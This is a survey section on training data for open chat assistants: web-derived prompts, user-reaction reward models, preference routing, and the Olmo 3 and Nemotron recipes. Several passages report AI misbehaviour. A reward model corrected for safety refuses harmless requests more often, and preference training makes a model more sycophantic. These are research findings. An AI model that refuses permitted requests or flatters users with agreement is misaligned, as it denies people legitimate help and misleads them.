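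They also ran a version of backtranslation on the same pages, with Llama 3 70B as the generator. It averaged 13.7 on four tests of instruction following, compared with 28.2 for WebR. The reproduction apparently used no human seeds, so it is not a fair test of Li and colleagues' full method. But the result is consistent with the earlier evidence from mathematics that student models learn more easily from human material once a model has reworded it.

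The page seems to matter more for the prompts than for the answers. When Jiang and colleagues skipped the revision step, so that the page no longer influenced the answers in the second mode, the average over three of the tests fell only from 28.4 to 27.9. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell more, from 34.2 to 31.6.

They also tested whether WebR's data could be merged with existing datasets. For the comparison set, they sampled 100,000 prompts from collections that included WildChat, ShareGPT and Alpaca. GPT-4o mini wrote the replies for both sets:

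| Training data for Llama 3 8B | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing prompts | 100,000 | 31.29 |
| WebR | 100,000 | 33.71 |
| Half of each | 100,000 | 35.60 |
| All of both | 200,000 | 36.36 |

Combining half of each prompt collection beat the better collection alone by 1.9 points without increasing the amount of data. This shows that two collections of prompts can complement each other when one model writes all the replies. It doesn't show what human prompts added, because the existing prompts were already a mixture of human and machine writing.

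### Real prompts as patterns

A generator can also learn from real prompts without reusing them. *From Real to Synthetic*, which introduced SynthQuestions, starts with 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, including OpenAssistant, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. After removing duplicates and incomplete conversations, the researchers had Llama 3 70B score the opening prompts on seven criteria and kept the 29,000 that met all of them.

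They then tried to reconstruct where each prompt might have come from. A script searched Google for the prompt's main concepts and kept the top result. From that page, Llama 3 70B generated a description of a user who might have asked the question and their motive. These reconstructions became examples for the reverse process, in which the smaller Llama 3 8B started from a new web page and generated a user, a motive, and the prompt.

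For example, one page describes a genetic test for thyroid samples. The model made up a medical researcher who wants to build a diagnostic tool and has read about the limits of current tests. In the resulting prompt, the researcher asks how to design a tool that detects several mutations at once without the high false-negative rate of existing tests.

An ablation supports the use of pages, users and motives. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts with the full method and another 100,000 by showing Llama 3 70B real prompts and asking for more. Llama 3 8B scored 15.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the first set and 10.6 or 10.9 after training on the second, depending on how the examples were chosen. Imitating human prompts was therefore much less useful than also giving the generator new material for its prompts. The experiment removed the page, the user and the motive together, so it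 cannot show whether the imagined people contributed anything beyond the pages.

The generated conversations reflect how the seed prompts were selected. The 29,000 prompts are only 1.5 per cent of the original conversations, and the researchers chose them for being demanding. That standard would have excluded a student's "Timetable?" and most of the short requests that simulated users also tend to miss. The generated users are unusually articulate, though their subjects may be realistic.

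In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) keep more of the original wording. They collected more than 20 million questions and requests and had a small model replace the specific details with labelled blanks, which produced about 18 million templates. A search model matched each web document with templates that the document could both fill and answer. Another small model filled in the blanks and copied out the answer, at least 80 per cent of which had to come directly from the document. A judge model then removed weak pairs.

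One document is an article advising doctors on how to write medical notes. The search matched it with a template based on someone's request for guidelines on writing a certain type of document, in a certain field, for a certain reader. The model filled the blanks with "medical note", "healthcare" and "physician", and the answer began with a short introduction followed by text from the article. The filled-in request is clumsy in places, but its structure came from the original person's request.

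How far the templates reflect what people ask chatbots is another matter. Stack Exchange and Reddit supplied about 80 per cent of the original questions, and GooAQ, a collection of Google search questions, supplied about 13 per cent. Only 5.5 per cent came from LMSYS and WildChat, and OpenAssistant supplied fewer than 4,000. The matching step then changed the proportions. In one run, which produced about 1.08 billion instructions, the sources were as follows:

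| Source of the template | Share of source questions (%) | Share of generated instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 47 | 1 or less |
| Reddit | 33 | 27 |
| GooAQ | 13 | 50 |
| LMSYS chats | 3 | 9 |
| WildChat | 3 | 6 |

Stack Exchange questions almost disappeared, probably because they are technical and fit few documents. About 15 per cent of the instructions follow requests to a chatbot, and most of the rest follow questions people asked a search engine or each other. The templates therefore come mostly from humans, but "user queries" is a loose description if it suggests conversations with an assistant. The instructions are varied, since the run used 4.3 million different templates and no template accounted for more than 0.09 per cent of the instructions.

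Patel and colleagues used the data to train models from scratch instead of tuning an existing base model. On a corpus of 300 billion tokens, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on FineInstructions scored 33.0 per cent on MixEval, a set of questions from academic benchmarks. Models of the same size scored 24.0 per cent after ordinary training on the original documents and 27.1 per cent after training on another set of generated questions and answers. The comparison with ordinary training favours FineInstructions, because the ordinary model was not trained to answer questions. The comparison with the other generated set is fairer, but the two methods differ in more than their templates. Patel and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the user-derived templates, although they did not test them against templates invented by a model.

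### Users who judge the replies

People supply text in all these designs, but they can also supply judgements. Chatbot users do this without being asked when they complain, correct a mistake or move on.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on users' reactions to replies in WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82 per cent expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. A language model sorted the follow-ups into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers told it to choose "neutral" when in doubt and discarded whatever remained in that group, which left 186,000 labelled replies.

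The reward model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about a reply $x$ in its conversation: whether its level $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7, which falls between a correction and engagement. Unlike preference data, this score needs only one reply to each prompt, which is all that most logs contain.

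Users' reactions can also be misleading. People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues had a model look for such cases and correct the labels. It changed only 572 of them, but the effect on a 4-billion-parameter reward model was large:

| Share of comparisons judged correctly (%) | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refusal is better | 28.5 | 90.4 |
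| Harmless request, answer is better | 97.0 | 72.0 |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the first row, but the second shows that the corrected model more often preferred to refuse a harmless request. A few hundred decisions by a language model thus determined much of what the reward model learned about safety, even though the data nominally came from users.

The positive labels also depend on interpretation. Few users express thanks, so most positive examples come from users who asked a relevant follow-up question. Such a question may indicate interest, but it may equally mean that the reply left something out.

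The reward model was still useful. When the wrong reply looked better, the 8-billion-parameter version picked the right one 69.7 per cent of the time, against 62.8 per cent for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0, below most of them. Peng and colleagues then used it to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by direct preference optimization, scoring new replies as Llama wrote them. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, against 60.4 with a conventional reward model. When they scored a fixed set of replies in advance, the average reached only 58.6. Human preferences go out of date, and a reward model partly solves this because it can keep scoring new replies after the users have left.

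Having more users also helped. Of two training sets of the same size, the one with ten times as many users produced the better reward model. This is an advantage of logs, since a small team of paid annotators could not easily match that number of people.

A project can also use the change that a complaining user asks for. If a user wants a summary, gets five paragraphs and writes "shorter, please", a model can shorten the reply, and the old and new versions then form a preference pair. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) prompts the rewriting model to follow the user's feedback but keep to safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. It also prompts a model to infer up to five of a user's preferences from earlier messages.

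The evidence for training on the content of user feedback is mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that it improved results on MT-Bench's short questions but not on WildBench's longer, more complex ones.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

Routing means sending paid annotators only the comparisons where their judgement is likely to improve the label, as RLTHF did.

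To choose those cases, a project needs to know when its model's judgements are uncertain. The gap between WildReward's scores for two replies is one possible signal. On one test, the scores differed by at least 0.2 points in about half of the comparisons, and the reward model was right in 87 per cent of these. Its accuracy over all comparisons was about 78 per cent, so it must have been right in about 70 per cent of the closer ones.

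Suppose people would be right 85 per cent of the time on either half. If they judged only the close comparisons, about 86 per cent of all the labels would be correct, at half the cost of having them judge everything. People would probably also find the close comparisons harder, which would make the saving smaller in practice. Peng and colleagues suggested passing uncertain cases to human experts but did not try it.

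Besides uncertainty, the kind of preference matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* separates preferences with uncontroversial labels from those on which people may reasonably disagree. It concludes that for some tasks, language models with tools are cheaper and far more efficient than people, and are the only practical choice for a project that cannot pay experts. It may therefore be better to have people judge matters of taste than check facts that can be found with a search engine.

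Other methods determine how many judgements to collect. According to *JABER* (2026), QUORUM divides a fixed budget between human and model annotators and can collect several judgements of the same item. *JABER*'s own method starts with an existing label and chooses the next check to minimise the expected loss. It accounts for the possibility that human and AI annotators share a bias, which would make their agreement weak evidence that the label is right.

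### What each design preserves

The designs differ in which human contribution survives and in what an outsider can trace:

| Design | Human contribution | Main cost | Realism | Diversity | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | Replies from the web, 3,200 seed pairs | Computing | Real writing, invented requests | Broad subjects | Each reply against its page |
| WebR | Source pages | $38.57 per 100,000 pairs | Invented requests, reworded text | As high as WildChat on one measure | The page, but not which facts the model added |
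| SynthQuestions | 29,000 prompts as examples, source pages | Computing | Plausible subjects, few casual requests | Broad subjects | The page and the imagined motive |
| FineInstructions | Question patterns, source pages | Computing, mostly with small models | Real patterns, few from chatbots | 4.3 million templates in one run | Answers against their documents |
| WildReward | Users' reactions | A model to label them | Judgements by the person who asked | Many users, two languages | The labels against the conversations |
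| Routing | Selected judgements | Human labels for a small share | Depends on the prompts | Depends on the prompts | Who labelled each item, if recorded |

The web-based designs are easiest to audit when the project publishes the source pages along with the pairs, but they don't solve the problem of consent. They also produce mainly single exchanges, so a project that wants realistic follow-ups still needs logs or a trained user simulator. Reactions in logs preserve the follow-up but have the same privacy problems as any log.

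Backtranslation suits a project with little money and an existing volunteer corpus because it can turn a small set of human examples into a much larger dataset. In one case, 3,200 conversations were enough to guide the selection of tens of thousands more. Logged feedback is a better choice for a project that already runs a chatbot, because it requires no extra work from users.

### Why dividing the work may beat pooling

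Dividing the work by role may succeed where Banerjee and colleagues' pooling failed, because dividing it gives the model fewer contradictory examples. This is an inference, since none of these studies compares the two approaches directly.

Suppose a pooled dataset contains similar prompts $x$ with replies from two sources. A share $\lambda$ come from people, who write replies $y$ with probability $h(y \mid x)$, and the rest from a model, with probability $m(y \mid x)$. Supervised fine-tuning then pushes the student towards

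$$\pi(y \mid x) = \lambda\, h(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, m(y \mid x)$$

The prompt doesn't indicate which kind of reply to give. A model that learned the combined data perfectly would reproduce one style or the other at random, while a weaker one may blend them into something worse than either, as may have happened with Banerjee and colleagues' mixed summarisation models. Taking all the replies from one source removes this conflict, and the other source can still contribute prompts, facts or judgements.

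Several results fit this explanation. Jiang and colleagues' merger worked when GPT-4o mini had written all the replies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Li and colleagues mixed two kinds of reply, but they added a sentence to each example to identify its source. The seeds had "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" and the web text had "Answer with knowledge from web search". With both sentences in the prompt at test time, the model won 66.5 per cent of comparisons, against 60.0 per cent for a model trained and tested without them. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain the difference.

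Some evidence also counts against a general rule. Pooling did help in the text-to-SQL experiments, perhaps because database queries leave little room for differences in style. The successful designs also differ from Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures in their models, budgets and training methods, as well as in how they divide the work.

A direct test would train two models using the same OpenAssistant conversations and the same generator. The first would train on the conversations pooled with generated pairs. The second would train on the same number of examples, all generated, with the conversations used only as seeds, prompts or a guide for selection. If the second model did better with replies of similar length, the likely reason would be that the conversations were used to help produce the training data rather than as part of it.

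---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out the HyPER framework and did not use Yizhong Wang's dissertation. According to the researcher's note, the tool refused the HyPER paper as "not to be used", with an instruction not to seek it elsewhere. The researcher left it to you to decide whether to use the dissertation chapter on the same work. If you clear it, it belongs under "Sending people the uncertain cases".

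## Is human conversation data still the bottleneck?

Human conversation data is probably no longer the bottleneck for open assistants in general. Developers of current open models have more real prompts than they choose to use, and other models write nearly all the replies. It is less clear whether developers can do without human judgements, because NVIDIA's recipes still use them and those of the Allen Institute for AI do not. In mathematics, coding and other work that a program can check, the largest recent gains came from more computing power and better tasks.

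An input is the bottleneck if more of it alone would improve open assistants more than the same effort spent on anything else. If $Q$ is an assistant's quality, $x_i$ is the amount of input $i$ and $c_i$ is the cost of one more unit, the bottleneck is the input with the highest

$$g_i = \frac{1}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i}$$

The derivative measures the gain from adding one more unit to what a project already has. An assistant may depend heavily on user prompts, but if another 100,000 would change little, prompts are not the bottleneck. The bottleneck also depends on what $Q$ measures, so one input can limit conversation while another limits mathematics. Developers rarely publish costs and gains in this form, but some come close by training models with one input added at a time.

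### What goes into current open models

Tulu 3, released by the Allen Institute in 2024, set the pattern of combining real users' requests with generated prompts. According to Djuhera and colleagues, its developers first filtered existing collections, including WildChat and OpenAssistant, for requests by real users. They then had GPT-4o write prompts in the voices of invented people to fill gaps in mathematics, coding, safety and instruction following. Conversational and creative tasks, such as editing and advice, made up only about a tenth of the final data.

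The institute's next family of models reused many of these sources. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 2,152,112 prompts for the supervised fine-tuning of its Instruct version, which answers without first writing out its reasoning. WildChat supplied 302,406 of them, Aya 99,987 and OpenAssistant 7,132, which together make up 19 per cent. Most of the others are exercises in mathematics, code, logic and the use of software tools. In the 7-billion-parameter Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the same three sources supplied 8 per cent. That share would be higher if each prompt were counted once, because many mathematics problems appear up to 16 times with different solutions.

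The chip maker NVIDIA publishes much of the training data for its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat as the sources of its chat prompts but doesn't give the number of prompts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reuses that chat data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers the largest model, describes a new set that starts from Chatbot Arena and WildChat prompts. GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, generates several replies to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best.

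| Model | Conversation prompts from people | Writer of the chat replies | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | WildChat, OpenAssistant and others | Mostly models | An LLM judge |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 409,525 of 2,152,112 | Mostly models, including GPT-4.1 | Pairs from a strong and a weak model, and a GPT judge |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 188,451 of 2,268,468 | DeepSeek-R1 | Pairs from a strong and a weak model |
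| Nemotron 3 Nano | LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat | GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B | HelpSteer3, Arena votes and synthetic safety data |
| Nemotron 3 Super | As for Nano | As for Nano | HelpSteer3, Arena votes and newer human judgements |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Chatbot Arena and WildChat | GLM-5 | A reward model, for choosing chat replies |

### Prompts

Olmo 3's developers tested their sources by adding up to 100,000 examples of one kind to a base mixture of 100,000. For the Instruct version, they trained an older Olmo model on each combination and averaged eight benchmarks:

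| Added data | Average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 5.8 |
| WildChat | 30.9 | 19.2 |
| Precise instructions | 30.7 | 5.5 |
| Academic tasks | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | 5.4 |
| Code | 28.7 | 5.8 |

WildChat gave the best average score, but almost all of the gain came from AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended chat. The other seven scores rose by about 0.3 points on average.

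The Think version started from a base mixture of reasoning data. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant raised its average from 39.2 to 44.2. Machine-written instructions from invented personas raised it to 45.9, and SYNTHETIC-2, a set of reasoning problems with verified solutions, to 47.3. The human prompts again gave the best AlpacaEval score. Different models wrote the replies in these sets, so the prompts alone don't explain the differences in scores.

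These experiments show the value of the first large batch of chat prompts. The next batch would probably add much less, since Olmo 3 Instruct's developers left most of the available supply unused. WildChat's larger public version has roughly ten times as many conversations as they used, and they capped WildChat at 35 per cent of the prompts for preference training.

Repetition is part of the problem. In an intermediate set of 57,819 examples for reinforcement learning, the developers counted 4,560 appearances of four characters, Natsuki, Monika, Sayori and Yuri, who seem to come from a single video game. They limited each character to ten examples.

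More prompts from the same kind of user would therefore add little. Prompts from people WildChat misses could still be valuable, especially speakers of poorly covered languages and people doing confidential work. Real follow-up messages are another gap. After the opening prompt, NVIDIA has a model play the user, guided for Ultra by hand-written strategies such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. Simulated users behave quite unlike real ones, which could plausibly make the finished assistant worse, though NVIDIA's recipes don't show by how much.

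### Replies

Training on more replies of the usual kind can even make a model worse. Olmo 3's developers took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and trained it further on replies from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The developers suspect that the new replies were weaker than those already used in its SFT.

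The same replies became useful when the developers paired each with a reply from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained the model to prefer the stronger model's reply. The average rose to 72.9. They call this method delta learning because it depends on the difference in quality within each pair.

Of everything volunteers once supplied, replies are the most clearly not a bottleneck, because these recipes hardly use them. For Olmo 3 Think, DeepSeek-R1 wrote new answers to the prompts from OpenAssistant and Aya, replacing the volunteers' answers. The Instruct recipe mentions replacing replies from older models such as GPT-3.5, so it may have kept the volunteers' answers. Even then, OpenAssistant accounts for one prompt in 300.

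### Judgements

Olmo 3 also shows how far preference training can go without human raters. The developers compared several ways of making pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, using nine benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| GPT judge with newer, stronger models | 55.4 |
| GPT judge, with deliberately weak rejected replies | 57.4 |
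| Delta learning | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT judge | 60.4 |

Better models did not improve the pairs of replies at first, probably because both replies were now good. Including weak models and rejecting the worst reply helped. The 8.5-point gain required no human ratings. But most of the benchmarks have right answers, and an LLM judge scores the only chat benchmark, so the table provides little evidence about whether people would prefer the result.

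Machine-generated preference data may make models too agreeable. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often models agree with users when they shouldn't. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate more than doubled after preference training and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more of this behaviour than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Both signals came from machines, so the comparison doesn't show that human raters would have prevented the problem. Human raters may also reward agreement, since people like being agreed with.

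NVIDIA still relies on people for preference data. For Nano, it trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, Arena votes and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a related model, reuses the same collection. For Super, NVIDIA added "some more recently collected human preference data" and used the reward model throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and in a separate final stage.

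NVIDIA can generate as many comparisons as it likes, yet it evidently considers fresh human judgements worth collecting. That is better evidence of their value than developers' complaints about scarcity. But it doesn't measure that value, because NVIDIA doesn't report how Super would have turned out with a reward model trained only on machine judgements. In the controlled budget comparison, human preferences beat cheap synthetic ones only at the largest budget, and even then not always.

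### Rights

NVIDIA could use only part of the Arena votes because it limited itself to data whose terms allow commercial use. For Ultra, it wanted search records from OpenResearcher, an open dataset with more than 97,000 examples of a model researching a question. It removed those whose sources lacked commercial clearance, which left about 21,700. Olmo 3's developers also discarded examples with non-commercial or unclear licences.

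Securing rights to existing data may be the best use of effort in some cases. Getting permission to reuse an existing set of votes takes negotiation and paperwork, whereas replacing it takes thousands of people. But the rights problem extends well beyond human conversations, since it also affects the OpenResearcher records, which a model wrote. Permission to use more data also helps only if the data is worth training on.

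### Two results from 2026

*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities, presents the strongest challenge to the need for conversation data. Like FineInstructions, its method teaches the model to follow instructions during its original training. The researchers started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and used models to generate questions about each passage, along with reasoning and answers, producing a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens.

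A script sets each question's type, difficulty, style and language, and the kind of user who asks it. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer. Without these, a model would learn to answer every question confidently. Models trained on the corpus get no reinforcement learning or separate instruction tuning.

The researchers trained three models of 600 million parameters that differed only in their original training data. One used the synthetic corpus, one used English Wikipedia and the third used educational documents from the web. The researchers then instruction-tuned the Wikipedia and web models on about 100,000 conversations from SmolTalk and 40,000 multiple-choice questions. The model trained on the synthetic corpus still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

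The result shows that a small model can learn to follow instructions without a later tuning stage. It doesn't compare human conversations with synthetic ones, because SmolTalk is itself largely machine-written. The models that wrote the corpus had learned from the output of a much stronger model, so that model's own tuning indirectly shaped the corpus. The researchers also tested only small models, mostly on knowledge and reasoning. In *NeMo Data Designer*, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) cite large-scale evidence that rephrased web text makes training more efficient when developers mix it with natural text, but not when they use it alone.

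In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) also changed the original training but kept human prompts for the later stage. They wrote a list of values for the assistant, called a constitution, and had a model write short first-person reflections based on it, which they inserted into about a tenth of the training documents. They then used SFT to train the base model on 300,000 single exchanges. About 270,000 of the prompts came from WildChat and the rest from safety datasets, and a model following the constitution wrote every reply.

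When the researchers kept the prompts but used the replies from the original datasets, much of the benefit to the assistant's values disappeared. They explain that SFT has to connect the assistant to the character introduced earlier in training, and replies in a different voice don't do this. They did not replace the WildChat prompts with generated ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the assistant needed real users' requests. It does show that real prompts remain a convenient default even when a model writes every reply, more likely because they are free and plentiful than because they are scarce.

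### Computing, tasks and base models

Each stage of training Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, an updated version, improved different things:

| Test | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

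Reinforcement learning here mostly uses tasks where a program can check that a solution has the right answer, code passes its tests, or a reply meets stated constraints. It more than doubled the mathematics score, but the chat score fell by ten points. Preference training raised the chat score most. This fits the view that judgements matter most for conversation, although models made all of these judgements.

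The clearest test of a single input varied the amount of computing. The developers had trained Olmo 3 Think 32B with reinforcement learning for 750 steps. After the release, they continued the run to 2,300 steps on the same dataset. IFBench rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and AIME 2025 from 72.5 to 78.1, while AlpacaEval, which measures chat, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The first two scores were still improving when the developers ran out of computing resources and stopped. They had also lacked the resources for a full set of experiments on which data to use. For checkable work, then, computing is a better candidate for the bottleneck than conversation data.

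The base model also limits performance. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored about 85 on MMLU after every stage in the original release, compared with 88.8 for Qwen3 32B. Olmo's developers trained it on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen. The gap between the smaller versions is wider, 77.8 to 85.4, and Olmo's developers attribute it mainly to Qwen's makers distilling their small models from a very large one. Conversation data is unlikely to close a gap in knowledge, as the Japanese experiments also suggested.

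Open developers now put much of their effort into environments, simulated settings in which a model acts over many steps and a program or a judge scores the outcome. Training for Nemotron 3 Nano included banking tasks and office chores such as sending e-mails and scheduling meetings. Nemotron 3 Super trained in 21 environments, and its synthetic customer-service conversations covered 838 domains, up from five for Nano. This breadth was necessary because training in one environment at a time made the model much worse at everything else.

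People still do some of this work, but they write tasks instead of conversations. For Super, NVIDIA expanded 565 financial questions written by experts into 366,243 examples, using a method similar to Self-Instruct. For Ultra, it worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer, and used professional assignments from the data company AfterQuery. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) extends this approach to Super's successor, with separate training runs for software engineering, constraints, tool use, charts and documents. A hard task with a reliable check can be reused as the model improves, while a written reply can stop being useful, as happened with Olmo 3.

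### The case for shared human feedback

In *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2024), Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that leading companies collect most human feedback and keep it to themselves. They looked to open-source software and citizen science for ways to sustain an alternative. Their main proposal is a feedback loop in which people use specialised open models, and their feedback both improves those models and is added to a common pool. Users would have a reason to contribute because the tool they rely on would get better, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers could not expect such improvement from week to week.

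Compar:IA and Chatbot Arena now publish votes from people who asked their own questions, and WildChat publishes what users typed. But open models still lack a feedback loop in which each model is trained on data from its own users. Olmo 3's list of prompt sources includes nothing from people using Olmo, and its preference data comes from models made by other organisations. NVIDIA uses public votes, but those votes compare whichever models a website offered.

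The smaller Olmo 3 Think is some evidence against the need for such a pool. Its average over ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 72.7 after preference training and 74.1 after reinforcement learning, all without human preference data. But benchmarks don't measure whose judgement an assistant follows. Olmo 3's developers had to filter out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. NVIDIA found that some of its teacher models wrote in support of particular political entities or national narratives, and removed examples with phrases such as "our party". Keyword filters can catch that kind of text, but not a teacher's or judge's milder biases about tone, caution or which side of a question deserves more space. An open project with no human feedback of its own has little to check those biases against.
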